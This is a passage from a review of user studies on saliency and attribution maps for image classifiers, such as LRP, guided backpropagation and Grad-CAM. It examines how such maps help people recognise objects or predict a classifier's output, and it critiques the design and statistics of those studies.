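Memory also complicates the comparison. Every face appeared in three series, one per method, so in 20 of the 30 series the participant had already seen the face. The first series for each face ended with 60 percent of the pixels visible, enough to recognise the expression. In later series, a participant could answer by recognising the person and recalling whether that person was smiling. The random order spreads this benefit across the methods on average, but an outline also helps people to recognise a person, so some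 of guided backpropagation's lead could come from participants recognising faces they had already seen.

Biessmann and Refiano could check this with their existing data by analysing only the first series in which each participant saw each face. That would leave 620 series, or about 207 per method. A new experiment could avoid the problem by showing each participant every face under only one method.

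The small number of faces also limits how far the result generalises. With sixty-two participants, the study estimates fairly precisely how each method did on these ten photographs, but only roughly how it would do on others. If three of the faces accounted for most of guided backpropagation's lead, a different ten might have produced a much smaller lead. The 2019 paper reports that accuracy was significantly higher with guided backpropagation at most steps, but it doesn't name the statistical test or say whether the test allowed for differences between faces.

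### Whether people followed the classifier's mistakes

In the 2019 paper, Biessmann and Refiano also warn that guided backpropagation made people repeat the classifier's errors. They measured how often participants gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on faces it had mislabelled. Between 6 and 19 percent of the pixels, participants tended to do this more often with guided backpropagation than with the other two methods. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a harmful side effect of intuitive explanations, which lead people to trust an algorithm too much.

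Participants never saw the classifier's predictions, so they can't have trusted them. Because there were only two expressions, the rate at which participants agreed with the classifier's mistakes is also just their error rate on the faces it misclassified. If the classifier labels a happy face "anger", any participant who gets that face wrong will also answer "anger".

That error rate can rise simply because people answer more often. In the table of invented numbers above, wrong answers double from 6 to 12 with guided backpropagation, even though the answers are just as reliable. Participants in the real experiment named an expression far more often with guided backpropagation, so we should expect some increase in wrong answers. Dividing the wrong answers by the number of times people named an expression would remove this effect.

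A mask could still lead people to repeat the classifier's mistake, even without showing them its prediction. By default, iNNvestigate explains the output with the highest value, so if the classifier labels a happy face "anger", the map ranks pixels by how much they counted toward "anger". A mask that reveals a lowered brow and hides the smile could make the face look angry. But guided backpropagation is unlikely to have this effect, because its maps barely change with the class being explained. The effect should be stronger with a method whose maps change more.

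Researchers could test for it by making two masks for each mislabelled face, one from the map for the classifier's answer and one from the map for the correct expression. If people made more mistakes with the first mask, the classifier's error would have influenced them. The existing data would provide little evidence, since only about four of the ten faces would be mislabelled if they were typical of the collection. The 2021 workshop version does not include this analysis.

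## Naming objects from revealed pixels

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) tested LRP in a revealed-pixel experiment with 102 photographs of animals and objects in 17 classes, many more photographs and possible answers than Biessmann and Refiano used. They compared LRP with occlusion, a classifier called ProtoPNet, and maps that people had made by hand, which serve as a human baseline. They didn't test the gradient or guided backpropagation, so their results can't confirm or overturn the ranking from the faces.

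Each round began with an almost black picture. More of the photograph appeared every four seconds, in 15 steps, starting with the highest-scored pixels. Participants typed the name of the class into a box that suggested completions. They could try again after a wrong answer, and a right answer ended the round. Seventy-six people registered and completed 3,836 rounds, about 50 each. Each participant could play 102 rounds, one per photograph, so they apparently saw each photograph under only one method. If so, they couldn't answer from memory, which was possible with the faces.

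### The four kinds of map

The handmade maps came from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning what and where to attend*. Players paint the parts of a photograph that best identify the object, while a neural network classifies the object from those parts alone. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps and nearly always favoured the face in photographs of animals. Linsley and colleagues also flashed partly masked photographs at 60 people, who had about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. Their accuracy peaked when the ClickMe maps had revealed only 6 percent of the pixels.

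*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of an image with typical parts learned in training and adds up the evidence. Dawoud and colleagues used only the location of the best match, taken from a 7 by 7 grid enlarged to the size of the photograph. Participants didn't see the matching learned part, so they missed much of ProtoPNet's explanation.

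The researchers used both LRP and occlusion to explain a ResNet-50 classifier. For occlusion, they slid a black 32-by-32-pixel square across the photograph. For LRP, they used a composite called "Epsilon Plus Flat", which is nearly the same as the preset in the face experiment but applies the flat rule to the first layer.

Sixt and colleagues found that a similar composite lost class information on ResNet-50. That matters little for naming objects, because a map that highlights the main object whatever the class would still do well. The grid pattern in some LRP maps, which Dawoud and colleagues attribute to the network's skip connections, may have meant that people needed more pixels to name the object.

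### How the choice of measure changes the winner

The last two columns of the table count the photographs on which each method needed the fewest pixels on average.

| Method | Recognition rate | Average pixels revealed | Average tries | Fewest pixels | Fewest pixels, without ClickMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | 0.81 | 3,007 | 1.63 | 43 | – |
| LRP | 0.84 | 3,332 | 1.49 | 16 | 35 |
| Occlusion | 0.75 | 3,146 | 1.49 | 29 | 50 |
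| ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 4,662 | 1.55 | 14 | 17 |

ProtoPNet had the highest recognition rate, and ClickMe needed the fewest pixels. Among the three computed methods, occlusion needed the fewest pixels on average and on more photographs than either of the others, but people also failed most often with it. LRP ranked first only on the number of tries, tied with occlusion.

ProtoPNet's recognition rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers revealed up to a sixth of each photograph for ProtoPNet. For LRP and occlusion, they stopped at 10 percent, or at the share ClickMe players had painted if that was larger. Their percentages imply about 65,500 pixels per photograph, so the limit was about 10,900 pixels for ProtoPNet and often only 6,550 for LRP. Some of ProtoPNet's extra successes may come from the extra pixels.

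The higher limit also made ProtoPNet look less efficient. If all steps within each method were the same size, each one revealed about 730 pixels for ProtoPNet and 440 for LRP. Someone who recognised the object and then spent four seconds typing would add one more step to the count, which would add more pixels to ProtoPNet's total than to LRP's.

LRP and occlusion had the same limits, so they are easier to compare. For both methods, 90 percent of the correct answers came by about 6,500 pixels. That figure leaves out rounds that ended without a correct answer. Multiplying it by each method's recognition rate shows that people had solved about 76 percent of all LRP rounds by that point and 68 percent of all occlusion rounds. LRP did better on this measure, although occlusion needed fewer pixels on more photographs. Both can be true if occlusion does very well on some photographs and badly on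 others. It did particularly badly on missiles, for example.

Dawoud and colleagues report no significance tests. If they spread the rounds evenly, each method had about 960 rounds, and the nine-point gap between LRP and occlusion is probably too large to be due to chance. The three-point gap between LRP and ClickMe might be due to chance. The counts of photographs are less reliable, because each method had only about nine rounds per photograph.

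In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) avoided unequal limits by revealing the same area for every method when they asked 43 people to identify objects. People were right 91.7 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7 percent with MorphoSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores whole shapes instead of pixels. Two other versions of SHAP reached 85.6 and 81.6 percent. Although participants were most accurate with Grad-CAM, they then chose MorphoSHAP as the clearest and most accurate explanation in 60 percent of trials and Grad-CAM in 15 percent.

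### LRP against the human maps

Dawoud and colleagues argue that an explanation that communicates the model's decision well should perform as well as a human-made map. They conclude that the methods they tested give people a nearly equal depth of understanding. But ClickMe players marked what identifies the object, not what ResNet-50 relies on. Their maps serve as a rough control, and people recognised 81 percent of the objects with them. An explanation could match that result without containing any information about the classifier, so this experiment has the same weakness as the face experiment.

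Even LRP's small lead over ClickMe may come from the study's design. LRP's limit was never lower than ClickMe's and was higher whenever players had painted less than 10 percent of the photograph. The ClickMe data also include how often players painted each pixel but not the order, so Dawoud and colleagues revealed the most-painted pixels first. This can uncover scattered clusters where a player moved the mouse quickly, and the players' own order might have been easier to follow.

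The LRP maps agreed only weakly with the human ones. Dawoud and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The correlation was almost always positive for LRP but rarely strong, and it was often around zero or slightly negative for occlusion and ProtoPNet. People can evidently recognise the same object from different parts of it. The weak correlation is not evidence against LRP's faithfulness, because ResNet-50 may rely on parts that a person wouldn't choose.

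The experiment had no mask of random pixels, so it's unclear how much LRP's ranking contributed to the 84 percent. The researchers also dropped negative relevance, so participants never saw what counted against a class. Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that showing only the highest-ranked 10 to 15 percent of a photograph's pixels could hide signs that the classifier relies on something irrelevant. Two of them, Samek and Lapuschkin, helped develop LRP. The team didn't say LRP was the best method, but it chose the LRP rules and the pixel limits.

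### People and a network on the same pixels

Dawoud and colleagues did not run ResNet-50 on the revealed pixels, which would have shown whether the pixels that help people name an object are also enough for the network to classify it. Three other teams made this kind of comparison, but none included LRP.

In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) had about 3,200 crowd workers name foods and animals as more of each photograph appeared. They also measured how accurately a ResNet-50 classified photographs that kept only the top-ranked pixels. The scores below are averages over the range from no pixels to all of them, so a perfect score is 1.

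| Method | Foods, people | Foods, network | Animals, people | Animals, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.619 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.311 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.265 | 0.592 | 0.294 |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.608 | 0.354 |
| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.136 | 0.354 | 0.137 |

People did better with guided backpropagation than with the gradient on both collections, as they had with the faces. The network also did better with guided backpropagation on foods, but it did better with the gradient on animals. This fits the idea that guided backpropagation helps people by tracing outlines, which a network may not need. Unlike the other experiments, this one included random pixels as a control. Compared with them, the gradient's ranking helped people a great deal with animals but only a little with foods. Grad-CAM did best throughout,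 probably because it reveals connected regions, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

The gap between people and networks can be much wider. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They removed pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until 5 percent remained (about 51 pixels). A ResNet-18 classified these remnants with 94.8 percent accuracy, almost as well as it classified the complete photographs. Four people scored 19.2 percent on similar remnants, where guessing would give 10 percent.

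Such a mask correctly identifies pixels that are enough for the network, but it would still do terribly in a naming task. It also may not show what the network normally uses. Another ResNet-18, trained separately, was right only 25.8 percent of the time on the same pixels, so the search may have found quirks of one network.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues at TUD Dresden University of Technology (2024), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, compared maps from people and from attribution methods on 60 photographs of places. They used four kinds of map to choose which 5 percent of each photograph to keep visible. Two kinds came from an earlier group of 25 people, one from their eye movements and the other from outlines they drew around the most relevant area. The other two came from applying Grad-CAM and XRAI to a ResNet-152. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions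 of the image.

In each trial, participants read a label such as "desert", saw the visible part of a photograph, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The 24 people in the first experiment could often reject a wrong label without recognizing what they saw, since a dark square is unlikely to belong to a desert. For the second experiment, with 24 new people, Müller and colleagues took wrong labels only from the most similar class, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The table shows people's error rates in this harder version and how often the correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

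| Photographs | Measure | Eye movements | Drawings | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | People's errors | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| | Network correct | 35% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Offices and dining rooms | People's errors | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| | Network correct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deserts and wheat fields | People's errors | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
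| | Network correct | 5% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

XRAI worked better than Grad-CAM on photographs of lighthouses and windmills, but Grad-CAM worked better on rooms. Grad-CAM often revealed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the more distinctive top. Indoors, it tended to reveal distinctive details such as the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI revealed chair seats and table legs that could belong to either room. The method a study favours can therefore depend on the photographs it uses. The 17 classes in Dawoud and colleagues' experiment were all objects or animals, so their results may not carry over to scenes.

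Müller and colleagues conclude that the results for people and the network largely agreed about the two attribution methods, but the evidence is thin, with only 20 photographs of each type. For deserts and wheat fields, the network did better with Grad-CAM by only three photographs to none. Indoors, it failed with every 5 percent mask. When the masks revealed more of the rooms, it did better with XRAI, whereas people had done better with Grad-CAM on the small masks. The network also had to choose among 365 classes while people only accepted or rejected one label, so we can't tell from their scores which was better at the task.

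People did about equally well with eye movements and drawings, but the network did far better with drawings on photographs of lighthouses and windmills. The eye-movement masks often consisted of scattered blobs, which Müller and colleagues suspect lowered the network's accuracy but not people's. On these photographs, the network even did better with the drawings than with either of its own attribution maps, although the people who made the drawings were not trying to explain the network. A network's success on the revealed pixels is therefore weak evidence that a map describes how that network works.

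## Predicting a classifier's output after seeing LRP maps

A prediction task tests whether people understand the classifier, which the revealed-pixel experiments do not. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used this task to test LRP maps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. People who had seen the maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for people who hadn't.

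### Cats, horses and an error-prone classifier

The classifier was a VGG16 network that the researchers had adapted to detect 20 kinds of object in Pascal VOC photographs. A photograph can contain several of these objects, so the network gives each class a separate score between 0 and 1 and outputs the classes whose scores pass a threshold. The researchers deliberately didn't aim for state-of-the-art accuracy because they wanted to see whether people could learn the classifier's limitations as well as its strengths.

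The 64 participants all had technical backgrounds. Each judged the same 14 test photographs, predicting for seven whether the classifier would report a cat and for the other seven whether it would report a horse. With each test photograph, they saw 12 similar examples and the classifier's result for each: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. They earned 8 pounds, plus 50 pence per correct answer.

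Half the participants also saw an LRP map beside every example. Within each half, 16 people saw a bar chart of the ten highest class scores and 16 didn't. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph.

The researchers chose LRP over LIME because most people in their pilot studies preferred maps that followed an object's contours. They used the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and coloured evidence for the class red and evidence against it blue. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf had found that this rule, applied throughout VGG-16, produces maps that depend little on the starting class. For a photograph of a horse and rider, the "horse" map may therefore have looked much like the "person" map. A composite, which uses different rules in different layers, might have given participants better information.

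### A gain of less than one answer

The difference of 5.6 percentage points amounts to about 0.8 more correct answers out of 14 (8.5 against 7.7). It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and having maps accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in participants' accuracy (η² = 0.063). The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 11 percentage points, or from almost no extra correct answers to about one and a half. The interval reflects variation between people but not between photographs, so another 14 photographs could give a different result.

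The class scores had no significant effect (p = 0.169). People who saw them were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent of the time for people who didn't. This gain is only slightly smaller than the gain from maps, so the experiment doesn't establish that maps help more than scores do.

Participants rated their confidence in each prediction on a four-point scale. The median answer was "slightly confident", and the four groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.770). The maps therefore didn't give people the false confidence that critics of explanations often fear, but they didn't make people feel they understood the classifier better either.

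Even with maps, participants did worse than if they had always answered "yes". The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs (six correct detections and four false alarms), so that strategy would have scored 71 percent. Participants didn't know this proportion, although the classifier had also reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples. A person who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 43 percent.

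### Where the gain fell

Across all four groups, participants correctly predicted the classifier's output for 79.4 percent of the correct detections, 46.9 percent of the false alarms and 36.7 percent of the misses. They expected the classifier to be right 67.3 percent of the time, but it was right on 42.9 percent of the test photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that people overestimate a classifier's accuracy on difficult images.

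The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the errors, 49.2 percent for false alarms and 43.8 percent for misses. These appear to describe only the people who had maps. If so, simple subtraction gives the results for the people without maps. All 64 participants together gave 256 answers about the four misses, and 36.7 percent of 256 is 94 correct answers. The 32 people with maps gave 128 of those answers, and 43.8 percent of 128 is 56. That leaves 38 correct answers for the people without maps, or 29.7 percent. The same calculation for the other photographs gives this table:

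| Test photographs | Correct with maps | Correct without maps | Gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct detections | 153 of 192 (79.7%) | 152 of 192 (79.2%) | 1 |
| 4 false alarms | 63 of 128 (49.2%) | 57 of 128 (44.5%) | 6 |
| 4 misses | 56 of 128 (43.8%) | 38 of 128 (29.7%) | 18 |
| All 14 | 272 of 448 (60.7%) | 247 of 448 (55.1%) | 25 |

The totals match the published accuracies, which supports this reading of the conclusion. Of the 25 additional correct answers, 24 were about the classifier's errors. People with maps answered "yes" slightly less often than the others (64 against 67 percent). They gave 18 fewer "yes" answers on the photographs the classifier had missed, but 7 more on the rest. They were somewhat better at recognising when the classifier would fail, which is what a user looking for flaws needs, but they were still wrong about more than half of its errors.

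Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the separate types of outcome. They had not fully balanced the order of the photographs, and they included no true negatives, in which the animal is absent and the classifier correctly doesn't report it. There were also only four misses. With 32 people in each half of the experiment, one photograph could account for all 18 additional correct answers.

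### What people noticed

The maps had a much clearer effect on what participants thought the classifier used. For each test photograph, participants listed two or three features they believed the classifier was sensitive to. The researchers sorted the answers into localisable features, which a map could highlight on or near the animal (such as ears, legs or a saddle), and general properties (such as colour, background or image quality). Localisable features made up 83.9 percent of the features mentioned by people with maps and 54.6 percent of those mentioned by people without them. For horses, people with maps mentioned the legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and colour and background less often.

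This shows that people took the maps seriously, but not that their beliefs about the classifier were correct. The researchers didn't check whether the classifier relied on the features people named. If background or lighting caused some of its errors, the maps may have distracted people from the real cause.

### A later experiment with a control map

The 2020 experiment can't show that LRP in particular caused the gain, because it included no other kind of map and no control map. Edge-detector outlines of the cats and horses might also have led people to think about legs and ears.

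*Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022) reports a follow-up study that included such a control. The study divided 144 participants equally among six kinds of map: LRP, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, two maps based on occlusion, and an edge detector. Participants estimated the classifier's score for a photograph on a five-step scale, first without a map and then with a map of that photograph.

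Average accuracy rose from 17 percent without maps to about 30 percent with them; guessing would give 20 percent. It rose significantly even in the edge-detector group, although that map contained no information about the classifier. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the photograph again. Accuracy was significantly higher with LRP and one of the occlusion maps than with the edge detector and Grad-CAM, so the content of the LRP maps helped in this task.

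Participants in Alqaraawi's experiment could see a map of the photograph they were judging, and the colours of an LRP map can reveal the classifier's score. The experiment also included copies of the photographs, altered in ways that people could hardly see but that lowered the score. The LRP maps of these copies were all in shades of blue, which made a low score easy to guess. Participants did better with LRP than with guided backpropagation on the altered photographs, but the two methods didn't differ significantly on the originals or over all the tasks combined. The experiment therefore didn't reproduce guided backpropagation's lead over LRP from the study of faces. It didn't test the plain gradient.

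Participants also chose which part of the animal, if covered, would lower the score most. On this task, LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did no better than the edge detector. The only map that did better was made by covering each body part in turn and measuring the change in the score, so it showed the answer almost directly.

### Two earlier studies without a gain

The same thesis describes two earlier prediction studies with VGG16 and the same LRP rule, neither of which found a significant benefit from maps. In a pilot study, 20 people browsed a large set of photographs before making ten predictions. Those with maps averaged 67 percent correct and those without averaged 65 percent. Two participants stopped relying on the maps after seeing them highlight things outside the object, but those maps may have been accurate, since a classifier can depend on the background.

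The other study had 64 participants and used photographs of horses, cats, cars and buses. It chose examples by how close their scores were to the test photograph's score, not by visual similarity. Half of the participants judged photographs with high scores and half judged ones with medium scores. Maps made no significant difference in either group, and participants with maps did slightly worse in the medium-score group. High scores were much easier to predict, with an average of 9.15 correct answers out of 12, against 6.47 for medium scores.

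These results weaken the evidence from the 2020 experiment. Counting both halves of the second study, the group made four comparisons between people with and without maps, and only one was significant. If maps never had any effect, four independent comparisons would produce at least one result below p = 0.05 about 19 percent of the time. But the 2020 experiment changed the design by using visually similar examples and asking people to list features, and either change could have made the maps more useful.

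### Absent parts, colour and lighting

An attribution map can score only the pixels in the photograph, so if a classifier misses a horse because its legs are hidden, the map cannot mark the legs. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps of missed animals usually highlighted very little and were of negligible use. Such a map can show that the classifier found little evidence of a horse, but not which missing features would have helped it recognise one.

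People can sometimes work out what was missing by looking at maps of other photographs. In the earlier study with 64 participants, one test photograph showed a horse whose legs weren't visible, and maps of other horses had highlighted the legs. Twelve of the 16 people with maps correctly predicted that the classifier would fail and gave the hidden legs as the reason. Four people without maps predicted that it would succeed because the face was visible. Such reasoning could explain why most of the gain in the 2020 experiment came from misses, even though the maps of missed examples showed so little.

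Colour and lighting are hard to show for a different reason. Contrast is a relationship between many pixels, and brightness can affect all of them at once. Suppose a dim photograph halves every pixel's contribution to the "horse" score. If the display scales each map to full brightness, the maps of the dim and normal photographs will look identical. Without scaling, the dim photograph's map will be fainter, but a viewer still can't tell that lighting was the cause.

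Maps also don't show how the classifier combines features. If the eyes and nose of a cat are both bright, the classifier may need both, or either one may be enough. Alqaraawi and colleagues found photographs in which covering a highlighted part, such as the cat's eyes, didn't change the classification, but participants who had seen the maps expected the score to fall. To predict the output for a new photograph, participants would need to know how much each feature matters and what happens when it is absent. The researchers therefore recommend adding information about overall brightness and contrast, as well as measures that cover many images, such as how sensitive the "cat" score is to the presence of a nose.

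Schuessler, who worked on the 2020 experiment, later concluded that attribution maps offer little benefit over showing examples. Schuessler's dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision* (published under the German spelling Schüßler), points out that a prediction task tests whether people know both which features matter and how the model combines them, so a wrong prediction doesn't reveal which of the two a person lacks.

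The next study, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), therefore asked 240 people only which features mattered. It used computer-generated images in which the researchers controlled each feature. They left out attribution maps, partly because a map can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as an object's shape and colour. Showing people example images with the model's predictions worked better than explanations based on visual concepts, and about as well overall as counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the prediction.

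## User studies of gradient maps and guided backpropagation without LRP

Several studies have tested simpler alternatives to LRP without including LRP itself. In the largest of them, Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's output after studying maps from one of six methods: the gradient, gradient×input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM. One further group saw no maps, and another saw control maps. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for one classifier and among the most useful for another.

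The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They kept only those who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and three attention checks. This left 723 people, or about 30 per group for each classifier.

### Three classifiers to predict

Each classifier chose between two classes and represented a different reason for wanting an explanation:

- The husky and wolf classifier was biased in the same way as the one built by Ribeiro and colleagues. It relied on the background, and the question was whether maps would help people notice.
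- The leaf classifier told apart two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, whose leaves have no distinguishing overall shape. People had to discover that details such as the veins or the leaf margin mattered.
- The fox classifier was a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. People had to work out when it would fail.

For the huskies and foxes, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help participants. Colin and colleagues didn't balance the leaves this way because they expected participants to know nothing about botany.

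### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues' Utility score is accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them. Participants took a test after 5, 10 and 15 examples, and the score summarises all three tests. For huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps scored 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent, an average of 82.5. People without maps averaged 61.6 percent, so Grad-CAM's Utility score was 1.34.

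An asterisk in the table marks a score significantly above that of the no-map group.

| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
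| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit for two classifiers, and gradient×input had no significant benefit for any classifier. The eight groups didn't differ significantly for foxes, so Grad-CAM's 0.90 is not good evidence that its maps did harm.

Scores in different columns aren't directly comparable, because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without maps. The maximum is 1.62 for huskies and wolves but only 1.33 for leaves, where the no-map group already averaged 75 percent. The gradient's score of 1.13 for leaves is about 39 percent of the possible improvement over the no-map group, while SmoothGrad's higher score for huskies and wolves is only 32 percent.

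### Why the gradient helped with leaves but not huskies

Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the features a classifier uses. The husky and wolf classifier relied on large areas of background. A gradient map breaks such an area into scattered specks, so a viewer may not realise that the whole area mattered. SmoothGrad reduces this noise, which could explain why it did better with this classifier. The specks do less harm when the features are thin, like veins and leaf margins, and SmoothGrad had no advantage there. Grad-CAM and occlusion maps are too coarse to pick out a single vein.

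This explanation fits the scores, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them. The differences for leaves were also small. People averaged 84.8 percent with the gradient and 82.6 percent with Grad-CAM, so an asterisk beside only one of these scores doesn't establish that the gradient was better.

People may also need practice to read a gradient map. After five husky and wolf examples, the gradient group scored 53.9 percent, slightly below the no-map group. After 15 examples, it scored 73.3 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the no-map group. Counting only the last test would raise the gradient's Utility from 1.06 to 1.17, while gradient×input would reach only 1.08.

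A method that helps people predict a classifier's output won't necessarily help them make decisions with it. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons, who diagnosed correctly 82.5 percent of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI system's prediction, and adding SmoothGrad maps raised it only to 88.5 percent. When the explanations led them to change a decision, 31 percent of the changes were wrong.

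### What the gradient×input result implies for LRP

LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient×input in ReLU networks, so maps made with LRP-0 in every layer would probably have helped these participants little either. The maps they saw may have differed from LRP-0 maps, because the formula in the paper by Colin and colleagues uses the gradient's absolute value. In the small network from earlier sections, that would give scores of 1 and 6 instead of LRP-0's −1 and 6. Participants may therefore not have seen which pixels counted against a class, whereas an LRP-0 map can show those pixels in a separate colour.

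The result doesn't apply to composites, which usually use a rule such as α1β0 in the convolutional layers. On the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, α1β0 located the right object much better than gradient×input. A composite might therefore be more useful for finding a large feature such as a snowy background, but less useful for telling two similar classes apart, because α1β0 loses information about the class.

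Alqaraawi and colleagues tested another LRP rule, α2β1. Their participants' accuracy with maps was roughly 1.10 times the accuracy without maps. But those participants studied different photographs and had technical backgrounds, so we can't use this ratio to place LRP in the table above.

### Faithfulness scores did not predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues used the deletion test to check whether unfaithful maps explained the fox result, but did not find lower faithfulness scores for the fox classifier than for the others. For huskies and leaves, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Two other faithfulness measures were no better at predicting usefulness.

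This is good evidence against choosing a map for people by its deletion score, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. Deletion scores depend partly on what replaces the removed pixels, so they may be a poor measure of faithfulness. The comparison also covers only six methods and three classifiers, and for the foxes the methods didn't differ reliably in usefulness, so there was no difference for the scores to predict.

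The researchers then considered whether some maps were too complicated to understand. They estimated each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. For huskies and wolves, simpler maps were more useful, but the leaf results were inconclusive. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity couldn't explain why they failed.

### "Where" but not "what"

Colin and colleagues favour an explanation based on the limit described earlier, that attribution maps show where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. The location is nearly enough for huskies and wolves, because anyone who sees the background highlighted can recognise snow, but it isn't enough for two kinds of fox that look alike.

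To test this, they cut out the patches that each method scored highest and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked using LPIPS, which is designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. Similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Methods tended to be less useful when the patches looked more alike, and Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop helping above some threshold of similarity.

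Integrated Gradients is an exception to that threshold. Its leaf patches had a similarity of 0.411, at least as high as for any method on the foxes, yet its maps significantly helped people predict the leaf classifier. The fox classifier may also have been hard to learn for reasons unrelated to the maps. Without maps, people scored 58.8 percent on the foxes after both five and 15 examples, while the no-map group for leaves improved from 70.1 to 78.6 percent. Fifteen examples may have been too few for people to learn when the network confuses two foxes.

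A direct test is to show people what the network detects as well as where, and see whether they improve. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) did this with a method that finds recurring visual patterns, or concepts, in a network's activations. The method shows example image patches for each concept, estimates how much the concept matters, and marks where it appears. On the same three tasks, it scored 1.53 for huskies and wolves, 1.15 for leaves and 0.87 for foxes. The extra information seems to have helped with huskies, where maps already worked, but not with foxes, where the lack of it was supposed to be the problem. Either CRAFT's concepts were too crude to capture the difference between the foxes, or "where but not what" is an incomplete explanation.

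Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, considers whether the problem also lies partly in the classifiers. If a network's reasoning is unlike a person's, even an accurate explanation may be hard to use. Fel therefore also worked on training networks to rely on the features people use. The thesis concludes that attribution methods can identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

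### How far the Utility scores can vary

A later experiment suggests caution about any single Utility score. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) followed the same procedure with 465 participants and adapted sets of photographs. CRAFT scored 0.89 for huskies and wolves, compared with 1.53 in its original test. The experiment didn't retest the gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so it's unclear whether their scores would change as much.

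On the fox task, no method scored higher than the no-explanation group this time either, not even Geng and colleagues' own. But the no-explanation group already predicted the classifier correctly 86 percent of the time, so the highest possible Utility was 1.17, compared with 1.67 for the same task in the 2021 experiment. The later result is therefore weaker evidence that explanations can't help.

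Geng and colleagues also criticise earlier work for not checking the assumptions behind its statistical tests. Their own accuracy data were heavily skewed, so they used tests that don't require a normal distribution. Colin and colleagues used the standard tests, and two of their significant results were fairly close to the threshold: SmoothGrad for huskies and wolves (p = 0.034) and Integrated Gradients for leaves (p = 0.03).

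### Guided backpropagation against Grad-CAM and LIME

Kares and colleagues compared guided backpropagation, which the Utility experiment left out, with Grad-CAM and LIME. Their analysis covers 166 graduates in information or communication technology. In each of 12 trials, participants studied three photographs from one ImageNet class, along with maps of a ResNet50's classifications. They then estimated the network's accuracy on that class and judged its answers for six other photographs.

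Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues registered a prediction that guided backpropagation would do best in both ratings and performance, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces. After finding that the research on edges was more mixed than they had thought, they presented the comparison as an open question.

The table gives the average results. The last seven rows are mathematical metrics that need no participants.

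| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated class accuracy, in points | Lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
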